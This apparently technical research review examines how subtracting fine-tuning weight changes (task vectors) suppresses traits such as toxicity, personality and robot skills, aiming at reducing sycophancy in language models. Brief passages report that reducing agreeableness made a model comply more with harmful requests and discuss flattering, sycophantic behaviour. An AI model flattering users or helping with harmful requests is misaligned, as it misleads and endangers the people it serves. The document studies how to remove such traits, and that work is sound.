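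The comparison with gradient ascent is less fair because Ilharco and colleagues tuned the strength of the subtraction but applied the gradient-ascent change at full strength. In an appendix, they scaled that change down by interpolating between the original model and the one damaged by gradient ascent. This gave a better trade-off between target and control accuracy than subtraction did.

Recognizing digits has no obvious opposite, so these results mostly measure forgetting rather than reversal. But on the handwritten digits of MNIST, subtraction lowered accuracy from 76.4% to 2.7%. Guessing would score about 10%, so the subtraction partly inverted the skill as well as removing it.

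On SUN397, a set of photographs of places, accuracy fell only from 68.3% to 50.8%. Ilharco and colleagues suspected the cause was SUN397's overlap with ImageNet, but leaving the overlapping classes out of the control test made little difference. They also found that subtraction tends to lower accuracy only a little on tasks where fine-tuning raises it only a little, and concluded that negation is harder when a model already shows the behavior strongly. SUN397 fits this pattern, since fine-tuning added 14 points, but MNIST does not fit it well, since fine-tuning added 23 points and subtraction removed 74. If this limitation is real, it matters for sycophancy, because a developer would want to subtract sycophancy from a model that is already very sycophantic.

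### Toxic text

In a language experiment, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on online comments with toxicity scores above 0.8 out of 1, then subtracted the task vector from the original model. They had each model generate 1,000 texts that began with the same provocative phrase and used a classifier to count the toxic ones. As a control, they measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles.

GPT-2 Large originally produced toxic text 4.8% of the time, and fine-tuning on toxic comments raised this to 57%. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model lowered its rate to 0.8% and raised its perplexity from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector changed neither measure. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments did worse than subtraction on both, with 1.8% toxic text and a perplexity of 17.2. Gradient ascent eliminated toxic text but destroyed the model, raising perplexity above ten billion.

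Adding the task vector raised the log-odds of toxicity by 3.27, and subtracting it lowered them by 1.83, a little over half as much. But the two edits may not have been the same size. Ilharco and colleagues tried coefficients up to 1 in steps of 0.1 and used the largest one that kept perplexity within 0.5 of the original, without stating its value. If log-odds are linear in the coefficient, subtracting 0.56 of the task vector would produce the measured drop. If they subtracted all of it, subtraction was only 56% as effective as addition. Sampling error adds more uncertainty. Only eight of 1,000 texts (0.8%) were toxic after subtraction, so the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.6.

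The two smaller GPT-2 models offer a better clue:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | After subtraction | Log-odds change from adding | Log-odds change from subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.7% | 62.9% | 2.5% | +3.79 | −0.40 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 4.3% | 54.5% | 1.8% | +3.28 | −0.90 |
| GPT-2 Large | 4.8% | 57% | 0.8% | +3.27 | −1.83 |

Adding the task vector had a similar effect on all three models, but subtracting it had much less effect on the smaller ones. For GPT-2 Small, the perplexity scores suggest that the search chose the maximum coefficient of 1 for subtraction. Subtraction raised perplexity by only 0.1, compared with 2.9 for addition. The limit was 0.5, so if perplexity changes smoothly, the search would have chosen a larger coefficient had one been allowed. If so, subtraction had roughly a tenth of the effect of addition. Even that small drop, from 37 toxic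 texts to 25, could be chance.

So the fine-tune probably did not reverse in the smallest model, while the result for the largest is compatible with either an exact reversal or a much weaker one. In Zhang and colleagues' LoRA experiment on GPT-2 Large, subtraction had a larger effect than addition. By the same calculation, their adapter raised log-odds by 2.1 when added and lowered them by 4.1 when subtracted, although the final toxicity rate of 0.1% probably rests on very few texts.

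Toxicity is also an awkward trait for testing reversal, because a text that is not toxic may be kind, dull or meaningless, and the classifier gives all three a low score.

### Personality at a coefficient of −1

The Big Five traits have two ends, so there is a clear prediction to test. Subtracting a task vector for high extraversion should make a model introverted, and subtracting one for low extraversion should make it extraverted. Sun and colleagues tried both kinds of subtraction for all five traits on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at α = −1, with the same interviews and 1-to-5 ratings as in their scaling experiments. The table gives the change in each trait's score from the original model:

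| Trait | Original score | High vector added | High vector subtracted | Low vector added | Low vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | +0.76 | −1.96 | −2.18 | −0.80 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | +1.24 | −0.89 | −1.63 | −0.43 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | +1.68 | −1.45 | −0.85 | −0.05 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | +0.45 | −1.64 | −2.91 | −0.64 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | +1.81 | −1.27 | −0.37 | −0.82 |

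Subtracting the high-trait vectors lowered all five scores, as predicted. Subtracting the low-trait vectors also lowered all five, although it should have raised them. Sun and colleagues write that subtracting a low-trait vector increased the score, but their published scores show a decrease for every trait.

The two columns of subtractions give a rough way to separate reversal from general loss. Suppose subtracting any of these vectors lowers the score by a common amount, and the vector's direction adds to that drop for a high vector and reduces it equally for a low one. On average, subtracting a high vector lowered the score by 1.44 points and subtracting a low vector lowered it by 0.55. The common loss is then about 1.0 point and the directional effect about 0.45. By this estimate, around 70% of the apparent suppression from subtracting a high vector is general loss that does not depend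 on which end of the trait the vector came from.

The common loss seems to have been in role-playing a person. The edited models' answers included disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings", even though the prompt told the models to imagine being a real person. A judge might reasonably give such an answer a neutral 3 for curiosity or kindness and a low score for anxiety. The scores fit this fairly well. After the low vectors were subtracted, openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness all moved down toward 3, extraversion stayed just below 3, and neuroticism fell to 1.75.

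Sun and colleagues attribute the disclaimers to overlap between the vectors. All ten came from fine-tuning on dialogue, so each one contains general conversational habits along with its trait, and subtracting it weakens those habits too.

Overlap cannot be the whole explanation if the model responds linearly. Adding the high and low vectors changed the scores by +1.19 and −1.59 on average, so their common effect, the mean of the two, was −0.2. Subtracting them should then have had a common effect of +0.2, but the measured value was −1.0. The ceiling on the scale probably hides part of the gain from adding high vectors, but not enough to explain the difference. It seems more likely that adding conversational habits changes little in a model that can already talk like a person, while removing some of them does real harm.

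### An inverted amplifier compared with a trained suppressor

Baines and colleagues got a much cleaner reversal when they inverted their LoRA adapters by multiplying the full weight change by −1. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adapters that amplified a trait suppressed it when inverted, and vice versa.

Baines and colleagues also tested inversion on frustration. Google's Gemma-3-27B-IT tends to express frustration when it cannot solve a problem, and in bad cases it writes pleas for help in capital letters. They gave it impossible problems in eight-turn conversations and had a judge score the frustration in its responses. The neuroticism amplifier increased frustration, and the suppressor reduced it. Inverting either one had about the same effect as adding the other.

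This is better evidence of reversal than the questionnaire results, because it worked in both directions and measured how the model behaved in conversation rather than how it described itself. It still covers only one trait on one model. The control adapter also changed the model's frustration, so the training procedure may have an effect of its own. A trained suppressor would include that effect and an inverted amplifier would reverse it, so the close match between them may partly be luck.

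Frustration may also be unusually easy to invert. When Gemma doesn't express frustration, its answers are normally calm and helpful, so making frustration less likely is enough to get the desired behavior, but many other traits have no such default.

For example, suppose that when someone asks a model whether it enjoys parties, it answers enthusiastically 40% of the time, says that an AI has no preferences 50% of the time, and says that it prefers a quiet evening 10% of the time. Suppose an extraversion amplifier multiplies the odds of enthusiasm against each of the other answers by 7.4, which is +2 in log-odds. If the effect is linear, the inverted amplifier divides those odds by 7.4:

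| Answer | Original | Inverted amplifier | Trained suppressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic | 40% | 8% | 14% |
| No preferences, as an AI | 50% | 76% | 17% |
| Prefers a quiet evening | 10% | 15% | 69% |

The inverted amplifier makes enthusiasm rare but leaves the ratio of the other two answers at the original 5 to 1, so the model becomes mostly impersonal rather than introverted. The last column assumes a suppressor trained on examples that express a liking for quiet evenings, which multiplies the odds of that answer by 20. The suppressor reduces enthusiasm less than the inverted amplifier does, but only the suppressor produces an introvert. Inverting a vector only moves the model away from what the vector's training examples contained, without teaching it what to do instead, as training on the opposite trait does.

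The training method might explain why the adapters from Baines and colleagues inverted better. Sun and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples, because earlier work had found it better than direct preference optimization at instilling traits. Those examples show the model which behavior to produce, but they don't specify an opposite behavior for the inverted edit to produce. Baines and colleagues began with preference optimization, which also trains the model against rejected answers, so inverting one of their adapters makes those answers more likely. This is a conjecture, since the two studies also used different data, and full fine-tuning differs from LoRA.

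The angles between the weight changes are consistent with it. As with the blended adapters in the previous section, write an amplifier as c + d and the matching suppressor as c − d, where c is what the two fine-tunes have in common and d is where they differ. The inverted amplifier is −c − d. It differs from the trained suppressor by 2c, so the two are identical only if the fine-tunes have nothing in common. If the amplifier and suppressor have equal length and their cosine similarity is ρ, then

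share of squared length that belongs to c = (1 + ρ) / 2

Sun and colleagues also found cosine similarities above 0.3 between vectors for opposite ends of a trait. By this formula, c makes up more than 65% of the squared length of a high or low vector. An inverted high vector therefore has a cosine similarity below −0.3 with the trained low vector, so in weight space it points partly away from the fine-tune whose behavior it is supposed to reproduce.

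In the adapters from Baines and colleagues, every amplifier had a negative cosine similarity with its suppressor, so c made up less than half. Along the first four main directions in which the ten adapters and the original model differ, each amplifier was also on the opposite side of the original model from its suppressor. This did not happen with training pipelines in which the teacher wrote only one answer of each pair, which supports the idea that the pairs matter.

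Some shared change remained, since the last of these directions separated the original model from all ten adapters. Baines and colleagues tried to improve the adapters by shifting them along that direction, but the adapters lost their traits. Cleaning up a vector after training may therefore be harder than training it on well-matched pairs.

Subtracting one group of adapters from another also removes much of c. *Do the Dials Turn One Thing*, an anonymous, unreviewed write-up, uses axes built this way to repeat the amplifier and suppressor comparison on another base model. It reports that the main result held at α = ±2 but the suppressors behaved worse than the amplifiers. If so, shared conversational habits are probably not the only obstacle to a clean reversal.

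### How far to subtract

If a trait has not disappeared at α = −1, a developer may want to subtract more. Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, measured the side effects of going further on image tasks, using an edit that resembles negation but does not subtract a task vector.

Their method transfers a task between models that have different architectures, which ordinary task vectors cannot do. It works in four steps:

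1. Fine-tune an image–text model on a task.
2. For a set of images and class names, record how much the fine-tuning changed the similarity between each image and each name.
3. Find a matrix A that approximately reproduces those changes in another model, when that model's image embedding (the vector that represents an image) is multiplied by I + A, where I is the identity matrix.
4. Fold that multiplication into the other model's last layer.

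To remove a task, they multiply by I − λA instead, where λ plays the part of a negative coefficient's size. They swept λ from 0.25 to 4 on four models and eight tasks, with ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, as the controls. The original models averaged 58.3% on the target tasks, 77.0% on CIFAR-100 and 71.5% on ImageNet. When the record of the task came from a different model, each further step in λ cost the following number of percentage points:

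| Increase in λ | Target accuracy lost | CIFAR-100 accuracy lost | ImageNet accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 22.1 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 10.8 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 4.1 | 7.1 | 8.2 |
| 2 to 4 | 8.0 | 24.7 | 25.4 |

Up to λ = 0.5, the model forgot the target task with little loss of control accuracy. Past λ = 1, target and control accuracy fell together, so the edit was no longer selective. When the record came from the model's own fine-tune, the edit stayed selective up to a slightly higher λ, but between 1.5 and 2 it also reduced accuracy more on both controls than on the target.

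These curves bend even though the edit changes the embedding in exact proportion to λ before the model rescales it to unit length. As with linearized models, control accuracy probably holds until the edit exceeds each image's margin, while target accuracy falls more slowly as it nears zero. Park and Cho advise using the smallest λ that produces enough forgetting. The side effects also varied a good deal between models. At λ = 1, OpenCLIP lost 1.9 points of CIFAR-100 accuracy for 27.6 points of forgetting, and EVA-CLIP lost 8.1 for 38.2, so a coefficient that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.

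For comparison, Park and Cho also subtracted ordinary task vectors at a coefficient of 1. Average target accuracy fell from 58.3% to 28.2%, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 71.5% to 70.0%, or about 98% of its original level, which passes the usual 95% rule. But CIFAR-100 accuracy fell from 77.0% to 63.5%, or about 83% of its original level, so a developer who checked only ImageNet would have missed most of the damage.

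Adding the same kind of task vector, by fine-tuning these models on a single task, also lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy, by 7.1 points on average, while subtraction lowered it by 13.4. The even part of the response, which is the same in both directions, is therefore a loss of about 10.3 points, and the odd part, which changes sign, is only about 3.2. The theory in an earlier section predicted that general damage would be mostly even.

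A similar split would make small subtractions the better choice for personality. Sun and colleagues tested only α = −1, where the common loss is an estimated 1.0 point and the directional effect 0.45, as calculated above. If the common loss grows with α² and the directional effect with α, they would be about 0.25 and 0.22 at α = −0.5. The total reduction would be a third as large, but almost half of it would be specific to the trait, compared with less than a third at α = −1. Testing several negative coefficients would show whether the two parts grow this way.

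### When subtraction does almost nothing

Subtracting a full task vector had the opposite problem in *MUSE*, an unlearning benchmark. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested eight ways to make 7-billion-weight language models forget either a set of BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. For each collection, they trained one model on both the text to be forgotten and other text it should remember, and a reference model on only the text to be remembered. A good method should make the first model behave like the reference.

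To get a task vector, they trained the first model for ten more epochs on the text to be forgotten, until it overfitted. They then subtracted the resulting weight change from the first model at a coefficient of 1. The scores below measure overlap with the correct text, from 0 to 100. "Passages" tests whether the model can continue an excerpt word for word, "facts" uses questions about the text to be forgotten, and "retained" uses questions about the text to be remembered.

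| Model | News: passages | News: facts | News: retained | Books: passages | Books: facts | Books: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Task vector subtracted | 57.2 | 66.2 | 55.8 | 99.7 | 52.4 | 64.7 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | 28.3 | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |

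Subtracting the task vector changed almost nothing. The model could still recite the Harry Potter books nearly perfectly, and a test for whether the text had been in its training data gave the same result as before. The paper's scores don't support its introduction, which says task vectors are "especially effective" at removing memorized text and sharply reduce the model's usefulness. NPO, by contrast, erased everything, including what the model should have kept.

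*Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning for LLMs* (2025) criticizes the news part of MUSE because its questions cover only a very small part of the text the methods are supposed to remove. This is a good reason to distrust small differences between methods, but it matters less for the subtraction result, because a method that removed much of the text would probably have changed the scores on a small sample too.

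The Who's Harry Potter method uses the same over-trained model but subtracts probabilities instead of weights. For each next token, it takes the difference between the over-trained model's probability and the current model's, multiplies it by a chosen constant, and subtracts the result from the current model's probability. On the news articles, this reduced word-for-word recall to about the reference level, but it also halved the score on retained text. The drop in recall suggests that the over-trained model differed from the current one in a useful way, but that subtracting the weight change at a coefficient of 1 did not use that difference.

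The task vector was probably too short. A model that can already recite a book makes few errors on it, and training changes the weights only in response to errors, so ten more epochs may have moved the weights very little. This would be an extreme case of the limitation Ilharco and colleagues described, in which a model already shows a behavior so strongly that more fine-tuning adds little. A coefficient larger than 1 might have worked better, since 1 has no special meaning when the task vector is this short, but the direction of such a small change might be a poor guide to what the model had memorized.

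Li, Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in the earlier Phi-1.5 experiment, where subtraction did reduce recall of the novels, because they measured the task vector on a model they had not yet trained on the novels. The two experiments used different models and measures, but they suggest that a developer who wants to subtract sycophancy should measure the task vector on a model that is not yet very sycophantic, even if the model they want to fix already is.

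## What else changes when a trait is subtracted

Even when subtraction suppresses a trait, it usually changes other behavior too. One reason is that the task vector also contains format, style and general skill from its training data. This is probably why the models that Sun and colleagues edited became worse at playing a human character.

Traits also share weights, so subtracting a vector that contained only sycophancy could still make a model less polite if both traits depend on some of the same internal features. Finally, moving a trained network's weights far enough in almost any direction damages the network. When Ilharco and colleagues edited CLIP, a random vector of the same length as the task vector reduced ImageNet accuracy just as much.

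Two comparisons can help separate these causes. Subtracting a random vector of the same length shows how much damage comes from the size of the step. Subtracting the vector from a control fine-tune, trained on similar data without the trait, shows how much comes from format, style and general skill. Any side effect much larger than those in both comparisons probably comes from features the trait shares with other behavior.

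### Ten robot skills, subtracted one at a time

Some of the most detailed measurements of side effects come from robot control. In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang and colleagues edited the policy of a simulated robot, a model of about 1.4 billion weights that takes in camera images and an instruction and produces movements. The policy had learned ten skills together. For each skill, they trained a separate expert from a shared starting model, computed its task vector, and subtracted that vector from the ten-skill policy. The edited policy then attempted all ten skills, 20 times each. The last column below gives the share of their original success rate that the other nine skills kept, on average, at α = 1:

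| Skill subtracted | Success before | Success after | Kept by the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 95% | 0% | 44% |
| Put the wine bottle on the cabinet | 100% | 0% | 64% |
| Open the top drawer and put the bowl inside | 95% | 5% | 51% |
| Push the plate to the front of the stove | 100% | 0% | 65% |
| Put the cream cheese in the bowl | 100% | 15% | 64% |
| Put the bowl on the stove | 100% | 100% | 44% |
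| Put the bowl on the cabinet | 100% | 30% | 10% |
| Turn on the stove | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| Put the bowl on the plate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Put the wine bottle on the rack | 95% | 0% | 0% |

Subtraction suppressed each of the first five skills while leaving the others partly working. The next three skills resisted suppression, and the last two edits destroyed the whole policy.

By the paper's own figures, the edits that failed to suppress their targets did more damage to other skills, on average, than the five edits that worked. After subtraction of the "turn on the stove" vector, for example, the robot could still turn on the stove every time, but the other nine skills kept only 37% of their success. The paper nevertheless remarks that the failed edits left other skills high.

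Wang and colleagues also tried a random vector of the same length as the drawer vector. It lowered success at opening the middle drawer from 100% to 75%, while the drawer vector lowered it to 0%. On three other skills, average success fell from 98% to 73% with the random vector and to 38% with the drawer vector. This comparison suggests that about two fifths of the damage to other skills came from the size of the change, though the estimate is rough because it covers only three skills with 20 attempts each.

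### A narrow range of useful coefficients

Success did not fall in proportion to α. The robot pushed the plate in 95% of attempts at α = 0.5, in 100% at α = 0.75 and in none at α = 1. The three resistant skills mostly still worked until about α = 1.25. At α = 1.5, both the target skills and the others failed, so a 0% success rate there is not evidence of selective removal.

As with the image classifiers, the damage may grow steadily but have no visible effect until the gripper starts to miss. Such sharp drops make it hard to choose a coefficient from a few measurements. A developer who tested the plate vector only at 0.5 and 0.75 would conclude that it did nothing.

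Small differences in α also had large effects on the other skills. For the middle drawer, α = 0.75 and α = 1 both reduced success on the target skill to 0%. But average success on the three skills that Wang and colleagues used for tuning was 75% at α = 0.75 and 38% at α = 1.

For each of the five suppressible skills, they chose the smallest coefficient that had reduced the target to 0%. They then tested the edited policies from 20 new starting positions:

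| Skill subtracted | α | Kept by the other nine | Success at the worst of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer | 0.75 | 78% | 35% |
| Wine bottle on cabinet | 1 | 65% | 0% |
| Top drawer and bowl | 1 | 48% | 0% |
| Plate | 1 | 65% | 0% |
| Cream cheese | 1.25 | 4% | 0% |

All five targeted skills stayed at 0% success, although a true success rate of up to about 16% could still produce 20 failures in a row. The other skills kept 52% of their original success on average, but four of the five edits completely disabled at least one skill they should have left alone.

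The cream cheese result suggests that a developer would often do better to accept a little of the unwanted behavior than to eliminate it. At α = 1, the robot still succeeded in 15% of attempts and kept 64% of its other abilities. Raising α to 1.25 eliminated the successes, but the other abilities fell to 4%. The starting positions also differed, although this had little effect on the three skills whose coefficient stayed the same.

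Each new vector needs its own coefficient sweep, even when the skill is the same. Wang and colleagues trained the middle-drawer expert three times, with the same settings but a different data order each time. Subtracting the three vectors one at a time at α = 1 left success rates of 0%, 70% and 5%.

### Several skills at once

When Wang and colleagues subtracted k skills together, they multiplied each vector by 1/√k, which keeps the total length about the same as a single vector's if the vectors are nearly perpendicular. The remaining skills averaged 10% success after two were subtracted, and no skill worked after three or more were. Subtracting two vectors one after the other at full strength also destroyed the policy.

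Part of the reason may be simple addition. Suppose that each vector, at full strength, lowers the log-odds of success at some other skill by d. If the effects are linear, k vectors at 1/√k lower it by

k × d/√k = √k × d

The damage grows even though the length of the edit does not. Subtracting two vectors does as much harm as subtracting one at α = 1.4, and subtracting three does as much as one at α = 1.7. A single vector destroyed everything at α = 1.5, so a collapse at two or three skills is roughly what we would expect even if the skills had no special interaction.

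Wang and colleagues tried to reduce the interference by making the vectors perpendicular to each other, or to the vectors of skills they wanted to keep. Neither method worked. At full strength the policy still collapsed, and at half strength the target skills still had success rates of 15% to 40%.

The vectors were already almost perpendicular before this correction. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.011 across the ten skills, and no pair exceeded 0.018. Similarity also did not predict how much subtracting one skill would damage others. Across four groups of robot tasks, the average similarity was between 0.013 and 0.014 in each group, but success at non-target skills after subtraction ranged from 6% to 62%. Within the main group, the rank correlation between similarity and the damage one edit did to another skill was −0.03.

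That fits the theory of linearized models, in which side effects depend on the angle between an edit and the gradients on another skill's inputs, not on the angle between two task vectors. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a measure closer to the theory predicted the damage no better. Wang and colleagues measured how sensitive the loss on one skill was to a small step along another skill's vector, and its rank correlation with the damage was −0.07. Either a full subtraction is too large for that approximation, or loss on single movements poorly predicts whether a whole task succeeds.

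Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the damage depends on how much behavior the skills share. In one group, every task was to pick up an object and put it in a basket. Subtraction suppressed three of the four targets there, but the other skills averaged only 6%. The hypothesis is plausible for that group.

They had more success predicting whether a target could be suppressed. To compute their score, they take a small step along the negated vector and compare how far the model's internal state moves on the target's inputs with how far it moves on other inputs. The score ranked the ten main skills fairly well but got the order wrong in another group, and it could not predict side effects. The two skills whose subtraction destroyed the policy both scored as good candidates.

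### Whether the skill was gone

The middle-drawer skill failed under three rewordings of the instruction that the unedited policy understood, so the edit had not merely disconnected one phrase. Wang and colleagues then ran a relearning test. They retrained the edited policy on the skill, and did the same with a starting model that had never learned it:

| Retraining steps | Edited policy | Model that never had the skill |
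|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 250 | 85% | 0% |
| 500 | 95% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 95% |
| 2,000 | 95% | 80% |

The edited policy was far ahead at 250 steps, but the other model had caught up by 500. Wang and colleagues interpret the early lead as a sign that subtraction masked the skill instead of deleting it.

The comparison also gives the edited policy an unfair advantage. The other model was the starting point for the single-skill experts, so it had apparently not learned the nine remaining skills either. The edited policy might have relearned faster only because it could already control the arm and recognize the objects. Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues use a policy trained only on the nine other skills. Retraining that policy the same way would show whether anything specific to the drawer remained after the edit.

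### From robot skills to traits

Some of this should carry over to language models because the arithmetic is the same and the policy contains a small language model. Each vector also came from a different training run than the policy it edited, as it usually would for a developer trying to remove sycophancy.

The percentages are less likely to carry over. A robot has to make many accurate movements in a row, and one slip can ruin the attempt. Each movement also changes what the robot sees next, so errors accumulate. A chatbot with similar damage might give a slightly worse answer, which suggests that side effects are smaller in ordinary conversation than in robot tests. A language model working as an agent over many steps is more similar to the robot.

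Robot skills are probably easier to separate than traits because each skill has its own instruction, whereas sycophancy has no separate set of inputs. A low score also means something different for robots, because any serious damage makes a robot fail at its target task, while a damaged chatbot may still flatter its user.

Larger models may also tolerate subtraction better. In OpenVLA, a robot policy with 7 billion weights, subtraction reduced the success rate on three targeted skills to 0% and left the other skills at 51% on average. Wang and colleagues describe the 51% as weak protection, but the unedited model averaged only 60% on the same tests, so the edited model kept about 85% of the original success rate. That figure is uncertain because each skill was attempted only ten times.

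### Personality and safety

Reducing a personality trait can also change how safely a language model behaves. In *Persona Cartography*, Baines and colleagues used the CoCoNot benchmark to measure how often models with their Llama adapters complied with harmful requests. Reducing agreeableness made the model comply more often.

Subtracting agreeableness made the model more willing to help with harmful requests, even though a disagreeable assistant sounds like one that would refuse. The definition of agreeableness included trust and compliance, but also altruism and concern for others, and losing those may have mattered more. Baines and colleagues found that moving along the agreeableness axis also changes sycophancy, so a developer who subtracted agreeableness to make a model less sycophantic might also make it more willing to help with harmful requests.

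On WildJailbreak, which mixes harmless prompts with harmful ones designed to get past a model's safeguards, increasing a model's agreeableness made it comply with fewer harmful prompts but refuse more harmless ones. No single adapter reduced compliance with harmful prompts while keeping refusals of harmless ones low, but combining the agreeableness and conscientiousness amplifiers did. A second edit can therefore sometimes offset the side effects of the first.

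Some changes had nothing to do with the intended trait. The control adapter that Baines and colleagues trained to leave all five traits alone affected both frustration and how often the model wrongly apologized. They suggest that the instruction to stay neutral, or some other part of the training, may alter the answers. Either way, someone who compares a trait adapter only with the unedited model will mistake effects of the training procedure for effects of the trait.

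Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They used a questionnaire about the model's own conversations to identify a trait they call initiative, then trained one adapter to increase it and another to decrease it. Both adapters made the model less epistemically cautious. Opposite traits are unlikely to cause the same side effect, so it more likely comes from something the two training runs share. If the response were roughly linear, subtracting either adapter would make the model more cautious, and a developer could easily mistake that for an effect of changing its initiative.

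### Limiting the damage

Much of the damage is avoidable in principle. Wang and colleagues compared several ways of removing the middle-drawer skill, all of which reduced success on it to 0%. A policy retrained without that skill averaged 96% on the other nine, about the same as the unedited policy's 93%, while the policy edited by subtraction averaged 74%. Gradient-Difference, which trains the policy to fail at the target while practicing the other skills, averaged 88%. Another method that used data on both the target and the other skills averaged 66%, so having data on the skills to keep did not guarantee a better result than subtraction.

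The simplest improvement is to leave out parts of the task vector that do not help. The robot policy has an "action head" that converts the output of its vision and language model into movements. Subtracting the whole drawer vector at α = 1 left three other skills at 38% success, but subtracting only the vision and language part left them at 70%, with the target still at 0%. Wang and colleagues also tried changing only the early, middle or late layers of the language model, but three target skills kept 80% to 100% success, perhaps because subtracting a smaller part of the vector also changes the model less.

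In *NegMerge*, Kim, Han and Choe (2024) instead choose which individual weights to change. They fine-tune the original model up to 30 times on the same task, using different training settings, to get one task vector per run. If a weight changes in the same direction in every vector, they average its entries. Otherwise they set its entry in the merged vector to zero. Subtracting the merged vector in the usual way changes only about 5% to 10% of the weights.

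On the standard CLIP benchmark with ViT-L/14, this lowered accuracy on the target tasks to 17.3%, compared with 19.2% for the best single vector. ImageNet accuracy was 72.1% in both cases. With ViT-B/32, the target accuracies were 20.8% and 23.6%. These gains are modest, and averaging all the vectors achieved some of them.

The difference is clearer when the vectors are added, because in the subtraction benchmark every method is tuned to roughly the same loss on ImageNet. Adding the merged vector for recognizing cars raised accuracy on cars to 87.1%, and accuracy on the control images was 61.7%. The plain average did equally well on cars, but its accuracy on the control images was 55.3%.

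Kim and colleagues argue that entries with conflicting signs reflect training settings more than the task. When they tested this by subtracting only those entries, accuracy on cars fell from 59.6% to 40.2%. Subtracting only the entries whose signs agreed lowered it to 27.4%. The conflicting entries were less useful, but they still contained a good deal of information about cars.

A more basic limitation for traits is that the method filters out incidental differences between training runs but keeps the effects of everything the training data has in common. If every fine-tune uses the same sycophantic conversations, the vectors will also share the effects of those conversations' length, layout and tone. Varying the format, style and subject of the sycophantic examples might work better, because the trait would then be the main thing the fine-tunes share. The main experiments in *NegMerge*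 are on image classifiers and do not test this.

### Separating general skill from the trait

In *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023; not the group that introduced LoRA) address the overlap between unwanted traits and useful skills. They trained two adapters for LLaMA-7B, an "expert" on ordinary instructions and answers, and an "anti-expert" on false answers to the same instructions. Writing a convincing falsehood takes grammar and a sense of what a plausible answer looks like, so subtracting the whole anti-expert also removes useful skills.

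Their method works on each row of the weight change separately:

1. Scale the expert's row and the anti-expert's row to the same length, and add them. The sum points halfway between the two, and they treat this direction as general skill.
2. Find the part of the anti-expert's row that lies along that direction, and set it aside.
3. Multiply the remaining part by a chosen constant λ and subtract it from the expert's row.

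If the two rows already have equal length, the effect is easy to calculate. As with the amplifiers and suppressors earlier, write the expert's row as c + d and the anti-expert's as c − d, with c as the shared part. Then

direct subtraction: (c + d) − λ(c − d) = (1 − λ)c + (1 + λ)d

extraction first: (c + d) + λd = c + (1 + λ)d

Both methods strengthen the difference between true and false answers by the same amount. Direct subtraction also weakens the shared part, removing it completely at λ = 1, while extraction leaves it unchanged. This is the same idea as the blended adapters of Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis, extended beyond one end of the blending range.

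The calculation fits the model's answers. With direct subtraction, they became noticeably repetitive above λ = 0.6. Even at λ = 0.6, when asked whether a tortoise or a hare is faster, the model chose the tortoise and then repeated itself at length. With extraction, the text stayed normal as λ increased.

Truthfulness improved less than stability. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the expert gave truthful answers 31.3% of the time. The best direct subtraction raised this to 32.3%, and the best extraction to 34.6%. With an expert trained on a second set of instructions, truthfulness barely changed, from 25.0% for the expert to 24.8% with direct subtraction and 25.5% with extraction.

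Subtraction worked better on toxicity. For the first expert, toxic replies to 200 test instructions fell from 12.5% to 10.0% with direct subtraction and to 6.0% with extraction. For the second, they rose from 14.5% to 16.0% with direct subtraction but fell to 10.5% with extraction. Hu and colleagues also found no large loss of knowledge, reasoning or instruction-following in the models they edited for truthfulness, though extraction did slightly worse on reasoning.

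Extraction relies on the two adapters sharing only what is worth keeping. If ordinary training data already contains some flattery, the expert and a sycophantic anti-expert will share a tendency to flatter, and the method will keep it.

### Weighting by importance

In *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation*, Daheim, Dziri and colleagues (2023) protected the weights that matter most for good answers. They worked with models that answer questions from a supplied document and sometimes add claims it does not support. They trained an anti-expert on unsupported answers and computed its task vector τ.

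To measure a weight's importance, they used an approximation of its Fisher information. This is the square of the gradient of an answer's log-probability with respect to that weight, averaged over many examples. It is large when a small change in the weight would noticeably change the model's predictions. They calculated one value, f₀, on ordinary conversations and another, f₁, on unsupported answers. With λ₀ and λ₁ as adjustable constants, the new value of each weight is

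θ = (1 − w)θ₀ − wτ, where w = λ₁f₁ / (λ₀f₀ + λ₁f₁)

A weight that matters mainly for ordinary conversation has a w near zero and hardly changes. But the formula also shrinks the original weight. If a weight is 0.50, its entry in τ is 0.06 and w is 0.1, the subtraction changes the weight by 0.006 and the shrinkage changes it by 0.05. Comparing this method with plain subtraction therefore tests the shrinkage as well as the importance weighting.

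The results were mixed. The table gives the percentage of answers that an automatic classifier judged to contain unsupported claims:

| Test data | Model | Unedited | Plain subtraction | Fisher-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Flan-T5 base | 24.3 | 19.4 | 18.1 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Flan-T5 large | 26.7 | 16.7 | 16.9 |
| DSTC9 (customer service) | Flan-T5 base | 6.2 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
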